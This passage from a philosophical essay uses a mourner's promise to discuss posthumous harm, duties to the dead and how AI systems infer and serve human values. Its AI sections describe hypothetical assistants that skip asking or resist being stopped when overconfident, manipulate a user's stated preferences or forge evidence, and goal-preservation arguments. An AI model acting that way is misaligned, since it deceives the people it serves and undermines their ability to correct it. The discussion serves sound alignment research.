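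Schachner and Carey explain this with the same kind of reasoning we used for Ada. Every possible movement fits some movement-based goal, so that class of explanation predicts nothing in particular. There are also so many of these goals that each one starts with a very low probability. A sensible observer will therefore prefer an ordinary purpose whenever one fits, and fall back on "he just wanted to do that" when nothing else does. This preference is also a reasonable way to limit the redescriptions that threatened to make every act rational.

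Ada's journey has an obvious result, the ashes in the village, so it isn't a pure case of this kind. An onlooker who saw her take a direct route would probably say that she wanted the ashes there. If she refused a lift and walked the last twenty miles, or circled the churchyard three times before burying the urn, the onlooker might start to think that how she did it mattered as well. We can't tell from the experiments which philosophical explanation of such acts the onlooker would then choose, since "he wanted to move that way" could describe a dance, a symbol or an expression of grief.

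Children may reason the same way. They often copy an adult's steps, such as tapping a box before opening it, even when they know the steps do nothing. *The role of context in "overimitation"* argues that they do this because they take the steps to be goals in themselves. If so, children could learn a mourning rite by copying it long before anyone explained it.

### Friendship as part of the explanation

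In most of these models a person wants an object or a place and pays to reach it. An onlooker who sees a woman carrying an urn will also wonder whose ashes they are. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, added relationships to the standard model by giving each joint action two costs, the physical effort and the discomfort that it causes the people involved:

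discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk here means how much an action exposes people to each other, as when two of them bite from the same burrito. Intimacy runs from 0 to 1, and γ determines how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy rises. If the risk is 0.8 and γ is 1, sharing the burrito causes a discomfort of 0.72 between near-strangers with an intimacy of 0.1, but only 0.08 between close friends with an intimacy of 0.9. Observers can therefore infer friendship from a shared burrito. They should be less confident if the pair could afford only one, because sharing was then the only way for both to eat.

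Chen and colleagues ran six preregistered experiments with 1,554 participants, who read short stories and judged what the people in them wanted, how hard the alternatives were or how close the people were to each other. They report that the model captured these judgements. The model concerns two living people who act together, so we can't apply it directly to Ada and Ben. But the general lesson still applies, because onlookers use what they know about friendship and funerals to decide which explanations to consider. Someone who knows that people often carry out the last wishes of close friends will think hypothesis 1 has a good chance from the start, and may infer from the 10,000 that Ada and Ben were very close.

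Everyday knowledge of this kind is hard to write into a program, so Chen and colleagues used language models to supply it. One component listed what else the people in a story could have done, and another scored each option for effort, risk and how well it satisfied their desires. A separate probabilistic model then made the inference.

### Language models as onlookers

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o can make this inference by itself, using choices that involve a cost. In one setting, a character stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The researchers asked GPT-4o which container he would open for all 243 combinations of what he likes, what he believes is in each container and what is really there. Its answers agreed best with a model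 of human reasoning that accounts for desires, beliefs and costs. But the test was easy, because the nearby box is the right answer 85% of the time.

They then recast every case as a choice at a film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, so the cost is time instead of distance. An observer who understands how costs and desires produce choices should treat the two settings alike. GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings correlated only moderately (r = 0.48). When it was given the choice and asked to infer the rest, its answers about beliefs carried over fairly well (r = 0.78), but its answers about desires hardly did (r = 0.18). An onlooker has to infer Ada's desire from a costly choice in the same way.

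Muchovej and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o would predict an action from the desires and beliefs it had inferred from that same action, and often it didn't. They conclude that the model has no consistent theory of other minds. That may be too strong, since they report no human scores on these consistency tests, and people might not be perfectly consistent either. The weak result for desires is harder to dismiss. However, they tested only one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. They expected other language models to do similarly, but the experiment can't show whether newer ones do.

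No published study appears to have tested whether language models can infer an agent's ends from a ritual, an act of grief or a sacrifice for the dead. *JaleesBench* (2026), which grades AI assistants as spiritual company, covers a related subject. In one case, a woman who found her mother dead eleven days earlier asks for help with a large fortieth-day gathering. An assistant scores well if it comforts her but declines to help organise ritual wailing, which is forbidden in the religious tradition the benchmark follows. Google's Gemma-4-31B, which helped to plan the event and described it as a form of catharsis, scored badly. Its reply attributes to her the end of emotional release, but the grade depends on whether the advice suits the tradition, not on whether she had that end. She may have wanted to honour her mother, or to satisfy the aunts who were asking for the gathering.

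A direct test could use Ada's story and the consistency check of Muchovej and colleagues. Researchers would describe the journey to a model, ask what Ada wants, and then ask what she will do if the notary writes that there is no money. It would be inconsistent to answer that she wants to keep faith with Ben but will cancel on that news. The researchers could then change the price, the secrecy or the funeral custom, and compare the model's answers with those of people who read the same stories.

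## What could make a sacrifice for the dead a legitimate value

An onlooker who has correctly worked out that Ada wants to keep her promise to Ben may still think it a foolish thing to want. People who call an end legitimate can mean at least four different things:

| Standard | What it asks about Ada's end |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Does it fit with her other preferences? |
| Reflection | Would she keep it if she knew the facts and had thought it through? |
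| Reasons | Does anything count in favour of having it? |
| Weight for others | Does it give other people a reason to help her, or at least not to stop her? |

An end can meet some of these standards and fail others. A man who wants to own every bottle top ever made may be consistent and clear-headed without giving anyone else a reason to hand over theirs.

### Consistency and reflection

Ada's preferences obey the axioms, so they are consistent. Another mourner might prefer carrying an urn himself to sending it by courier, sending it by courier to keeping his money, and keeping his money to carrying the urn. To be consistent, he has to give up one of these preferences, but the axioms don't determine which.

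Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online encyclopedia entry, discusses someone whose preferences between pizza toppings are circular in the same way. Its suggestions for helping this person include offering all the toppings at once to see which one they choose, and explaining circular preferences to them and asking what they would like us to do. The mourner could try either method on his three options, and he might well choose to carry the urn. His inconsistency gives him a reason to think again, but it doesn't show that caring about the dead is a mistake. Ada's consistency doesn't show much in her favour either, since the axioms allow any end.

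Reflection is a more demanding standard. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred would want if he knew better, so Fred's volition is for box B. Arbital lists three ways to extend a person's wishes like this: giving them more knowledge, letting them consider more arguments, and letting them understand themselves better.

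People would give up some sacrifices for the dead if they knew more. A woman who buries food with her father because she thinks he will be hungry would presumably stop if she learned that the dead don't eat. Ada's end doesn't depend on a belief like this, because she already thinks Ben no longer exists. New facts could still change her plans. She might learn that Ben was confused by morphine when he asked her, and that the day before he had wanted his ashes scattered at sea. She would then doubt that the journey keeps faith with Ben, but she would still want to keep faith with him.

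She may also have read Smart and thought hard about what a hospital could do with 10,000. That leaves self-knowledge. In one of Arbital's examples, a person campaigns against green shoes and believes he does it out of goodness. If he could see a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. Ada's printout might show that she is mainly ashamed of having visited Ben so rarely in hospital. Some people in her position would then lose interest in the journey, while others would take their shame as a sign that they owed Ben something.

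Nobody can run this process on Ada, and Yudkowsky thought that people are too bad at predicting its result, and too fond of interfering in other people's lives "for their own good", to rely on such predictions in daily life. A critic, for instance, may assume that the process would support his own view. A friend should extend Ada's wishes only as far as she would readily agree to if someone explained it to her. If she has heard the argument for keeping the money and still disagrees, her friend should accept her decision. Yudkowsky also allowed that reflection has no predictable result for some wishes, so whether Ada still wanted to go might depend on which philosopher she read first.

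Reflection starts from what a person already cares about, so it may leave a terrible end in place. A man who wants revenge could know everything relevant, hear every argument and still want it. To criticise him we need a standard that applies to the end itself.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Hume denied that there is any such standard. The British philosopher Derek Parfit answered this view with an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future pleasures and pains as other people do, except that he doesn't care at all what he will feel on any future Tuesday. Given a choice between mild pain on Wednesday and agony on Tuesday, he chooses the agony. He doesn't believe that pain hurts less on Tuesdays or that someone else will feel it, and when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

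Parfit thought this preference was plainly irrational. The man has a reason to avoid agony because of how it feels, and it feels the same on any day of the week. Neither standard we have applied so far explains what is wrong with him, because his preferences on Monday can satisfy all four axioms and he has no false belief for further information to correct.

A Humean can point out that the man's attitude changes every Tuesday, so he keeps making plans he will regret. This is a fair criticism of how his preferences change, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the preference he has on Monday. The Humean can also accept the counterintuitive conclusion that the man is strange but not irrational. The example is convincing because almost everyone agrees that people have a reason to avoid their own future pain. It is harder to apply to an end like Ada's, since people disagree about whether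 there is a reason to have it.

A critic might say that Ada resembles the man, because she attaches great importance to something that makes no difference to anyone. But the example can also be used in her defence. Imagine that Carl keeps secret promises to his friends even when this is very hard for him, and even when a friend lives abroad and would never discover a breach. If the friend dies, Carl drops the promise at once, and his only reason is that the friend is dead. That is a good reason if the dead cannot be helped. Otherwise, it seems arbitrary in much the same way as not minding a future pain because it will be on a Tuesday.

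### Can the journey do anything for Ben?

In *Posthumous Harm*, Heathwood (2026) gives his impression that most people think nothing that happens after you die can benefit or harm you. Only one of the three main theories of well-being clearly supports that view.

| Theory | What is good for a person in itself | What the journey does for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure and freedom from pain | Nothing, because he feels nothing |
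| Desire satisfactionism | Getting what the person wants | Fulfils his wish to rest in his village |
| Objective list theory | Certain things, such as knowledge, whether or not the person wants them | Depends on the list |

Heathwood illustrates the last row with an example in which the actor Christopher Walken dies believing that Quentin Tarantino will win an Oscar the following year. On the view that false beliefs are bad for people, Walken's life contains one more bad thing if Tarantino loses. Similarly, Ben died believing that Ada would take him home, and she can now make that belief true or false.

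The main argument that events after death can be good or bad for a person starts with a case about someone living. Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but are polite to his face. He never finds out, so he never suffers from it. Many people think this is still a misfortune for him. If they are right, something can be bad for a person without affecting his experience, so the fact that Ben will never experience anything again doesn't show that nothing can be bad for him.

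The American philosopher Joel Feinberg made the same argument about reputation. He imagined people hearing lies about him and despising him for them, without his ever learning of it. He thought this would harm his interest in having a good name, and he asked why it should matter if he had died before the lies spread. His argument relied on distinguishing the fulfilment of a want, which is the wanted thing happening, from the contentment people usually feel when they believe it has happened. The arrival of the ashes can still fulfil Ben's want, although he can no longer feel content about it.

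Ernest Partridge, who criticised Feinberg in 1981, agreed that there is no logical difference between the living man who never learns of the lies and the dead one, and concluded that the lies harm neither. He suspected that we find this hard to accept about the living man because we can't quite believe that the lies will never affect him. Someone might turn him down for a job, or an acquaintance might become cold. We also know about the lies, and may be mistaking our point of view for his. Partridge argued that a person has an interest in something only if it can matter to him. Once Ben is dead, the arrival of the ashes can't matter to him, so it is no longer in his interest.

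Partridge's explanation is plausible for lies, which people tend to find out about. It works less well for Robert Nozick's experience machine, which could give someone a lifetime of any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people think they would be better off having the same experiences in the real world, and fear of discovering the truth can't explain this judgement, because the example rules out discovery. A hedonist can still reject the judgement. Heathwood notes that some philosophers argue in the opposite direction, from the claim that the dead can't be harmed to the view that only experience matters.

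### Which of Ben's wishes count

If fulfilling a wish can benefit someone who never learns of it, we need to know which wishes have this effect. Parfit imagined that he met a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, felt sympathy, and strongly wanted the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never learns of it. It is hard to believe that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. He recommended counting only desires about the person's own life. Ben's wish about his remains seems to meet this condition. The dying man in Smart's story wanted a jockey club to have his money, which is less clearly a wish about his own life.

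Another way to exclude the stranger is to count only aims, meaning things the person has acted to bring about. Ben asked Ada to take him home, so his wish qualifies. The philosopher Mark Overvold preferred a stricter rule that counts only desires for events that can't happen unless the person exists at the time. This excludes every wish about what happens after death.

A harder problem comes from wishes that a person no longer has. Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son wanted to ride a roller coaster when the son turned fifty. If the son has lost interest by then, it seems nobody needs to take the old wish into account. But Ben doesn't want anything now either, so perhaps we can ignore his wish too. Heathwood considers several ways to distinguish the two cases.

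One explanation is that many wishes depend on our still having them. I want to go for a walk this evening, but only if I still feel like it then. The boy's wish was probably of this kind, while Ben's wish for Ada to take him home didn't depend on his still having it after his death. This explains the ordinary roller coaster case. But even if the boy had insisted that he wanted the ride whether or not he later went off the idea, it seems wrong to say that he loses anything at fifty by staying on the ground.

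The son changed his mind, whereas Ben merely died, but that doesn't seem to explain the difference, because we would still ignore the son's wish if he had lost it through a blow to the head.

Heathwood also considers the possibility that frustrating an old wish does harm the person, but that we may disregard the harm because it lies in the past. An example from Parfit gives this some support. A patient wakes up in hospital and can't remember whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it tomorrow. Most of us would hope for the ten hours yesterday, although that means more pain overall. If past harms don't matter to our decisions, we can ignore the boy's wish, but we can also ignore any harm that Ada does to Ben by staying at home, since on the most popular theory that harm lies in the past too. Ben's posthumous interest would then be real but irrelevant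 to what Ada should do.

One reply is that the patient cares more about his own future pain than his past pain, but his sister may not. Another is that preferring past harms to future ones may make sense for pain but not for frustrated wishes. Neither explains why we should ignore the boy, so someone who thinks Ben's wish counts may have to admit that the boy's would count a little too. I expect most people would find this odd, but not absurd.

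### When would Ben be worse off?

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death has not come, and when it has come we no longer exist. The same argument applies to everything that happens after death. It relies on what the philosopher Jeff McMahan called the Existence Requirement: nothing can be bad in itself for a person at a time when the person doesn't exist. The cause of the harm can come before the person exists. For example, a company can harm a child by dumping toxic waste near a house two years before the child is born there, but the illness comes during the child's life.

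If Ada stays at home, philosophers who believe in posthumous harm have four main answers to the question of when Ben is worse off.

| When Ben is worse off | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| While he was alive and wanted to go home | A later event seems to affect the past |
| After his death, because something of him survives | What survives may not be Ben, or may be incapable of being worse off |
| After his death, although nothing of him survives | This abandons the Existence Requirement |
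| At no particular time | Other harms, such as headaches, clearly happen at particular times |

Feinberg first suggested that a person's interests survive their death, and that these interests are what we harm when we wrong the dead. He later withdrew this because it treated each interest as if it were a little person. In *I Owe It To Her*, Franchitti (2026) sketches a version in which the dead person's projects, relationships and works together make up the survivor. She points out that a living person who lost all of these, along with everyone's memories of them, might hardly count as the same person. But she accepts that it is hard to defend treating such a varied collection as someone we can harm, and she looks elsewhere for the source of our obligations to the dead.

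The most popular answer is that Ben was worse off while he was alive. George Pitcher, who defended it in 1984, denied that this requires causes to work backwards. In his example, as Franchitti reports it, if the world blew up during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, it would already be true during Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president. The explosion would make this true without causing anything to happen to Reagan. In the same way, if Ada stays at home, it was already true in the hospital that Ben wanted something he wouldn't get.

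James Stacey Taylor, a philosopher who doubts that we can harm the dead, accepts that later events can make earlier descriptions true in this way, but he asks for an argument that harm works like this too. Heathwood thinks the argument is simple. If having a frustrated desire is bad for you while you have it, and Ada's decision makes Ben's desire a frustrated one, then the desire was bad for Ben while he was in the hospital.

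Heathwood's reply shows that the view is coherent, but a critic can reject its first premise. Ada's promise comforted Ben in the hospital, but it is strange to say that he was also worse off that afternoon because she would later change her mind. People don't usually think they have got what they want until it happens.

But dating the harm to the time of the wished-for event has odd results even for the living. In one of Heathwood's examples, a woman has recently become a fan of the Los Angeles Dodgers and wants them to have won the 2018 World Series, which they lost. On this view, the defeat was bad for her in 2018, before she cared about baseball. Someone who already believes that unfelt frustrations are bad for people can reasonably accept Pitcher's answer as the least strange of the four, but it won't persuade anyone else.

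### Distance in time and distance in space

Katja Grace questioned why time should matter here. If your preferences can't be fulfilled at times when you don't exist, she asked, can they be fulfilled in places where you don't exist? People want there to be milk in the fridge before they open the door, and they want a brother in another city to be alive. Nobody thinks these wishes are impossible to fulfil because the person who has them is somewhere else.

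One reply is that we care about the news from distant places, which usually reaches us eventually. Grace answered that anyone who says this should be indifferent to assaults on the people they love, as long as they never find out. Few people are indifferent to that. Ada shows the same concern for what happens outside her own mind when she refuses the pill that would give her a false memory of the journey.

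Grace also pointed out that it is unclear where a person begins and ends. If a person is a series of brief selves, the one who wants milk is gone by the time the fridge door opens. If a person includes everyone who feels a lot like them, they may outlast their body. She doubted anyone would want a wish's importance to depend on which definition we happen to choose.

The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a wish must overlap with its fulfilment. But Partridge can still object that I exist somewhere while I am away from my fridge, so the milk can matter to me, whereas when the ashes arrive, there is nobody anywhere to whom they could matter in this way. Grace's defender can answer that Ben exists in another part of time, as the brother exists in another part of space. This raises an old dispute about whether the past is as real as the present, though people visit graves whichever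 side they take.

Grace thought there was no fact about which concept of fulfilment is the true one. Concepts that require the person to be alive and concepts that don't are both consistent, so we have to choose the one that best fits what we care about. If she is right, the argument about whether the journey benefits Ben is partly about how to use the word "benefit", and Ada can leave it to others.

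### What Ada owes Ben

Ada might wrong Ben by breaking her promise even if she can't harm him. Heathwood mentions several possible explanations of posthumous wrongs that don't involve harm, such as a violation of the dead person's rights or a breach of a promise to them. Partridge himself thought it wrong to break deathbed promises, though he explained this through the interest that living people have in secure promises and wills. (Ada's secrecy greatly weakens that explanation, as we saw when we looked at custom.)

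In 2021 Taylor argued that a promise doesn't provide an easy alternative, because none of four leading accounts of why a promise binds us to the person who receives it supports an obligation to keep our promises to people who are now dead. Applying each account to Ada shows the difficulty.

| Account | Why Ada's promise would bind her to Ben | What changes when Ben dies |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | It gives Ben control over whether she goes | He can no longer insist on the journey or release her from it |
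| Trust | She invited Ben to trust her | He no longer trusts anyone |
| Assurance | Ben wanted to be sure that she would go | He has no further need to be sure |
| Reliance | Ben relied on her | He can't suffer from having relied on her |

A defender of these accounts could reply that Ben may have turned down a cousin's offer to carry the urn because he was relying on Ada. If she stays at home, his reliance deprives him of the burial he wanted, but this is a loss to Ben only if the dead can lose something, which Taylor denies. A defender of the trust account could also argue that Ada betrays the trust Ben had when he was alive, just as she might betray a sleeping friend who isn't trusting anyone at that moment. But the friend will wake up and may discover what she did.

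Taylor held that breaking such a promise could still wrong the living, so we might have a reason to keep it. He was concerned with people who give meaning to their lives through projects that will outlast them, and who ask others to look after those projects. They would have reason to complain if they could no longer count on anyone's word. But this gives Ada little reason to go, because nobody living knows about her promise or relies on it, and it is hard to identify anyone she would wrong by keeping the money.

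Other philosophers think we can owe something directly to people who can't respond. Albrecht (2018), in *Graveside and Other Asymmetrical Promises*, starts from the fact that people who make a promise at a grave consider themselves bound by it, and argues that such a promise can bind them directly to a person who can't acknowledge it. If so, Ada's case is easier, because Ben heard her promise and accepted it. Scarre (2021), in *Do We Have Moral Duties to Past People?*, counts keeping promises to the dead among the duties that come from being a moral agent who must treat other persons as ends in themselves.

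Ott disagrees in *Are There Duties To The Dead?* He describes Mrs White, who devoted much of her working life to a small laundromat, and her son Jimmy, who has to decide what to do with it after she dies. Ott argues that Jimmy can't have a duty to his mother to keep it open, because there is no longer anyone he could owe it to.

Part of this disagreement concerns what makes a promise binding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theories hold that people have the power to bind themselves directly by promising, without depending on a convention or on the other person's expectations. On such a theory, Ada became bound at the bedside, and the fact that Ben can no longer expect anything doesn't obviously release her. It would also be odd if his death released her, because he asked for something she could do only after he died, so the promise would have expired before she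 could keep it. I think this is a strong reason to believe that deathbed promises still bind, but it doesn't answer Ott's question about who could now demand that Ada keep hers.

### If Ben gains nothing

Even if Partridge is right and the journey does nothing for Ben, Ada's end would still meet the standards of consistency and reflection, since she never thought Ben would feel any benefit. Whether she has a reason to hold it depends on whether reasons must come from somebody's good.

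Many ends that people take seriously don't obviously benefit anyone. A mathematician may want to finish a proof that nobody will read, and a caver may go to some trouble to avoid damaging a rock formation that nobody will visit again. Bennett's account of expressive reasons offers one explanation of how Ada could have a reason to act without benefiting anyone. Franchitti offers another, based on her friendship with Ben. Close friends commit to caring about each other's interests and don't expect that commitment to end when one of them dies. We bring purple flowers to a grave because the person loved purple. On Franchitti's account, the dead person remains the reason for the commitment, even though nobody is left to receive what we owe.

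This explains why Ada has a reason to go and a stranger with the same 10,000 does not. But Franchitti also relies on the claim that some of the dead person's interests continue, which Partridge rejects. The argument is safer without that claim. Ada made a commitment to a living man about what she would do after his death, and she can treat that commitment as a reason while accepting that he no longer has any interests. A strict Humean will say this only redescribes what Ada cares about. Someone who agrees with Parfit that ends need reasons can at least see what Ada's reason is, but can see no reason for being indifferent to Tuesdays.

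Ada's reason may require very little of other people. An airline clerk who learns what is in the urn has reason to handle it carefully and not laugh at her, because the journey matters to her and she is paying for it herself. He doesn't have to contribute to her fare. If she were spending hospital money, which Smart proposed to avoid, the patients would have a strong complaint whatever her reasons.

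We can change the story to separate what others owe to Ada from what they might owe to Ben. Suppose Ada dies of a heart attack in the capital, and the owner of her hotel finds the urn with a note explaining where it should go. The bus fare is 20. If dead people's wishes can give others a reason to act, the owner has both Ada's and Ben's to consider, but if only living people's concerns count, he has just his own feelings and those of anyone who might find out. People who think he should at least consider taking the bus are treating the dead as having some claim on strangers, even if they can't say how the dead could benefit.

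### Counting the dead in combined preferences

The hotel owner has to weigh only two people's wishes against his own convenience. Governments and economists have to combine the preferences of millions. Welfare economics, which studies how to compare policies by what they do for people, often represents this with a sum:

W(policy) = sum over everyone who counts of u(person, policy)

Someone first has to put everyone's utilities on a common scale, because the numbers we derived for Ada have no fixed unit and can't be compared with Ben's. The formula also leaves open whose utilities to include. If utility measures experience, we can leave out the dead without changing anything, since no policy affects how they feel. But economists usually take utility to represent preferences, and Ben's preference about his ashes is as definite now as when he expressed it. If satisfying a preference counts even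 when the person never learns of it, leaving Ben out requires a separate argument.

One argument is that if the dead had equal votes, they would outvote the living. By common estimates, more than 100 billion people have died and about 8 billion are alive, a ratio of over twelve to one. The dead would vote according to religious and political opinions from thousands of years of history, and the living could not persuade them to change their minds.

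This objection is strongest if the dead vote on everything. We could instead follow Parfit and count only their wishes about their own lives, such as what happens to their remains and their good name, so they would have no vote on modern taxes. But even modest wishes add up. If each of 100 billion people wanted an undisturbed grave of two square metres, the graves would cover 200,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of Great Britain.

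Another solution is to let old wishes fade. If a wish loses 2% of its weight every year after death, it has about 13% of its original weight after a century. Around 60 million people now die each year. Even if that had always been so, the combined weight of all the dead would be no more than:

60 million × (1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + ...) = 60 million / 0.02 = 3 billion

This is well below the 8 billion living people, but the rate is hard to justify. A man who died in 1726 wanted his grave left alone as much as Ben wanted to go home, and giving his wish less weight just because of the date looks like another version of the preference about Tuesdays. A better justification is that circumstances change, so an old wish is less likely to fit the present world.

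Including the dead in the total also risks counting one wish twice. If Ada's utility already rises because Ben's ashes reach the village, adding Ben's utility gives his wish a second effect on the total. That may be right if we think both of them have something at stake, but not if we think only Ada does, because his wish has already had its full effect through her utility.

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition raises the same question about who counts. It is a proposal for what an extremely advanced AI should do, if its builders could reliably give it such a complicated goal. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act where these wishes agree. Yudkowsky said that a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one among 60%. If the dead were counted, they wouldn't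 automatically win because of their numbers, but a large group of them with firm convictions could still block a great deal.

Arbital recommends starting only with the living. It acknowledges that the usual reasons for excluding others don't work well for the dead. Some of the dead, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, contributed to the project, and their extended wishes would be less alien than those of wasps or beings from elsewhere in the universe. Its main argument is that "everyone now alive" is a simple group that people could agree on without endless bargaining, and that the living can choose to include the dead later. If most people's extended wishes favoured including the physicist Leo Szilard, the AI could include him. If they didn't, Szilard wouldn't be there to object.

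The last point explains why excluding the dead is safe, but not why it is fair. Infants and uncontacted tribes couldn't complain either, and Arbital includes them, partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes. A commenter on the entry listed several rival groups, including all humans who have ever lived, and doubted that any was obvious enough for everyone to settle on. The boundary also gives people a bad incentive, because they can change whose wishes count by keeping allies alive or killing opponents before the AI starts work.

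The outvoting objection is less serious when we extend people's wishes than when we hold an ordinary vote. Arbital imagines ancient Greeks instructing a superintelligence to aim for glorious deaths in battle. Few of us would want to live under that instruction, but a Greek who knew what we know and had heard the arguments against war might withdraw it. But Yudkowsky's method starts from a detailed model of each person's mind, and for nearly everyone who has died, we have nothing to build one from. The wishes we attributed to them would mostly be our guesses.

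Ben is a little better placed, because Ada remembers what he said. Under Arbital's version, his wish would count only through living people who care about it. If Ada died before the AI started work, his wish would count only if other people, on reflection, wanted to honour the wishes of dead strangers.

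## Whether a reasoning system can come to respect or share such a value

Suppose three computer programs deal with Ada while she plans her journey, and each has correctly inferred that she wants to keep her promise to Ben. The first is a pricing program that an airline uses to raise its revenue. The second is Ada's booking assistant, whose end is to serve whatever she values. The third is run by a charity for mourners, and its end is to get people's ashes to the places where someone promised to take them. All three would help her get a seat, but they would act differently if she announced that she no longer cared about the promise.

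| Program | Attitude to Ada's end | What it does if Ada stops caring |
|---|---|---|
| Airline's pricing program | Recognises it | Offers the seat to someone else |
| Ada's booking assistant | Respects it | Cancels the booking |
| Charity's program | Shares it | Looks for another way to get the urn to the village |

### Recognising an end without caring about it

Recognition alone can leave Ada worse off. With the utilities we gave her, she would pay up to about 23,300 for the journey. If the pricing program treated her as an ordinary tourist, it might charge her 10,000. Once it infers why she is travelling, it can more than double the price.

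The same program may still choose special handling for the urn. Suppose this handling costs the airline 50 and reduces the chance of losing the urn from 2% to 1%. If the airline has to pay 10,000 for a lost urn, the handling saves it 100 on average, so it is worthwhile. If the compensation is only 1,000, the handling saves 10 on average, and the program sends the urn with the ordinary luggage. This kind of cooperation can be reliable while the incentives last, but it doesn't protect Ada when nobody would notice a failure.

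### A system that serves what Ada values

In 2011 the computer scientist Daniel Dewey proposed "value learners". The designer of a value learner gives it several candidate utility functions and a rule for what counts as evidence for each. It then chooses the act with the highest value:

value(act) = sum over histories of P(history, given the act) × [sum over candidates U of P(U, given the history) × U(history)]

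Ada's assistant might have two candidates: that keeping the promise is one of her ends, or that she values only the money. Let c be its credence in the first, meaning the probability it assigns to it. If the journey is sure to succeed:

value(book) = c × 0.7 + (1 − c) × 0 = 0.7c

value(do nothing) = c × 0.3 + (1 − c) × 0.3 = 0.3

The assistant should book once c is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Ada's own threshold for setting out was the same, but she was unsure whether the journey would succeed, while the assistant is unsure whether she wants it.

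In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and their colleagues turned this idea into a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The person therefore has a reason to teach the robot, and the robot has a reason to watch and ask. In 2017 they analysed a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or let the person decide. If asking Ada doesn't reduce the reward and she always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.7c + 0.3(1 − c), or 0.3 + 0.4c, to her assistant.

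| Credence that the promise is an end | Book without asking | Do nothing | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

If Ada always answers correctly, asking is never worse than the other options, but its advantage disappears as the assistant becomes certain. An assistant that was certain and wrong would have no reason to ask her or to let her stop it. If she gave the wrong answer one time in ten, perhaps from embarrassment, asking would be worth only about 0.64 at a credence of 0.95, and the assistant would do better to book without asking.

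A program that learns its ends may also have a motive to influence what it learns. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when some types of agent have this problem. Suppose the assistant adopts whichever utility function Ada's next answer supports. It can score 0.7 if she says she cares about the promise but only 0.3 if she says she doesn't, so it would gain by persuading her to say she cares. Armstrong also described an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem. Here, adding 0.4 to the assistant's score whenever Ada says she doesn't care would remove the motive.

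The candidates themselves may be badly chosen. Soares points out in *The Value Learning Problem* that a machine will act as its makers programmed it, which may not be what they intended. If every candidate describes only Ada's state of mind, the assistant could do well by sending her a forged photograph of the urn in the village. If she died in the capital, an assistant that served only her future contentment would have nothing left to do, while one that served her preferences over whole histories would still try to get someone to take the urn on the bus.

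Russell wants machines to pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, agree that uncertainty is essential but object that what people want is not always good. They argue that a machine should also be able to judge which ends there is reason to have, and that this would explain what kind of uncertainty it needs.

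This might make a machine less willing to help Ada. If it agreed with Smart about promises to the dead, it could refuse to book her ticket. But it might conclude that people should decide for themselves how to spend their money, and help her for that reason. Russell's design makes Ada's preferences authoritative from the start, while Wright and Sparks would make respect for her preferences depend on the machine's judgement.

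### Intelligence does not determine ends

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means, which an agent can use for any end. The thesis implies that the pricing program need not start caring about Ben, even if it became intelligent enough to understand Ada fully. Understanding how much the promise matters to Ada would improve the program's predictions without giving it a reason to want the promise kept.

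Bostrom notes that Hume's view of motivation supports the orthogonality thesis but that the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if the belief that a promise matters could move an agent by itself, a stronger desire might override it. A highly intelligent system might also never form that belief, or might plan well without anything we would recognise as beliefs and desires. Parfit's man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays may be irrational, but he could still plan very well.

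The thesis has some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated ends, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which are likely or easy to build. It allows for a very intelligent machine that cares about Ben's ashes as much as Ada does, and for one that doesn't care about them at all.

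### Why an agent would keep the ends it has

Suppose someone offers Ada a pill that would permanently remove her concern for Ben. If she took it, she would stay at home, content, with her 10,000. But she has to decide while she still cares about him, and by her present utilities the journey is worth more than staying at home, so she refuses. Bostrom argues more generally for goal preservation, on the grounds that an agent is more likely to achieve its present ends if it still has them later. His argument applies only to ends, since agents change their means whenever they learn something useful. It fits the bias towards goal preservation that Gallow derived from random desires.

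The argument also makes it harder for anyone else to acquire Ada's end. Dora never knew Ben and values only her money. A different pill would make her as loyal to him as Ada is, but she would then spend 10,000 on taking his ashes home. By her present utilities, this would take her from 0.3 to 0, so she refuses the pill for the same reason Ada refuses hers.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, which discusses the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig's work on machine goals, describes a strong version of this argument. An agent that cares only about maximising its utility function will never choose an action that it can predict would alter that function.

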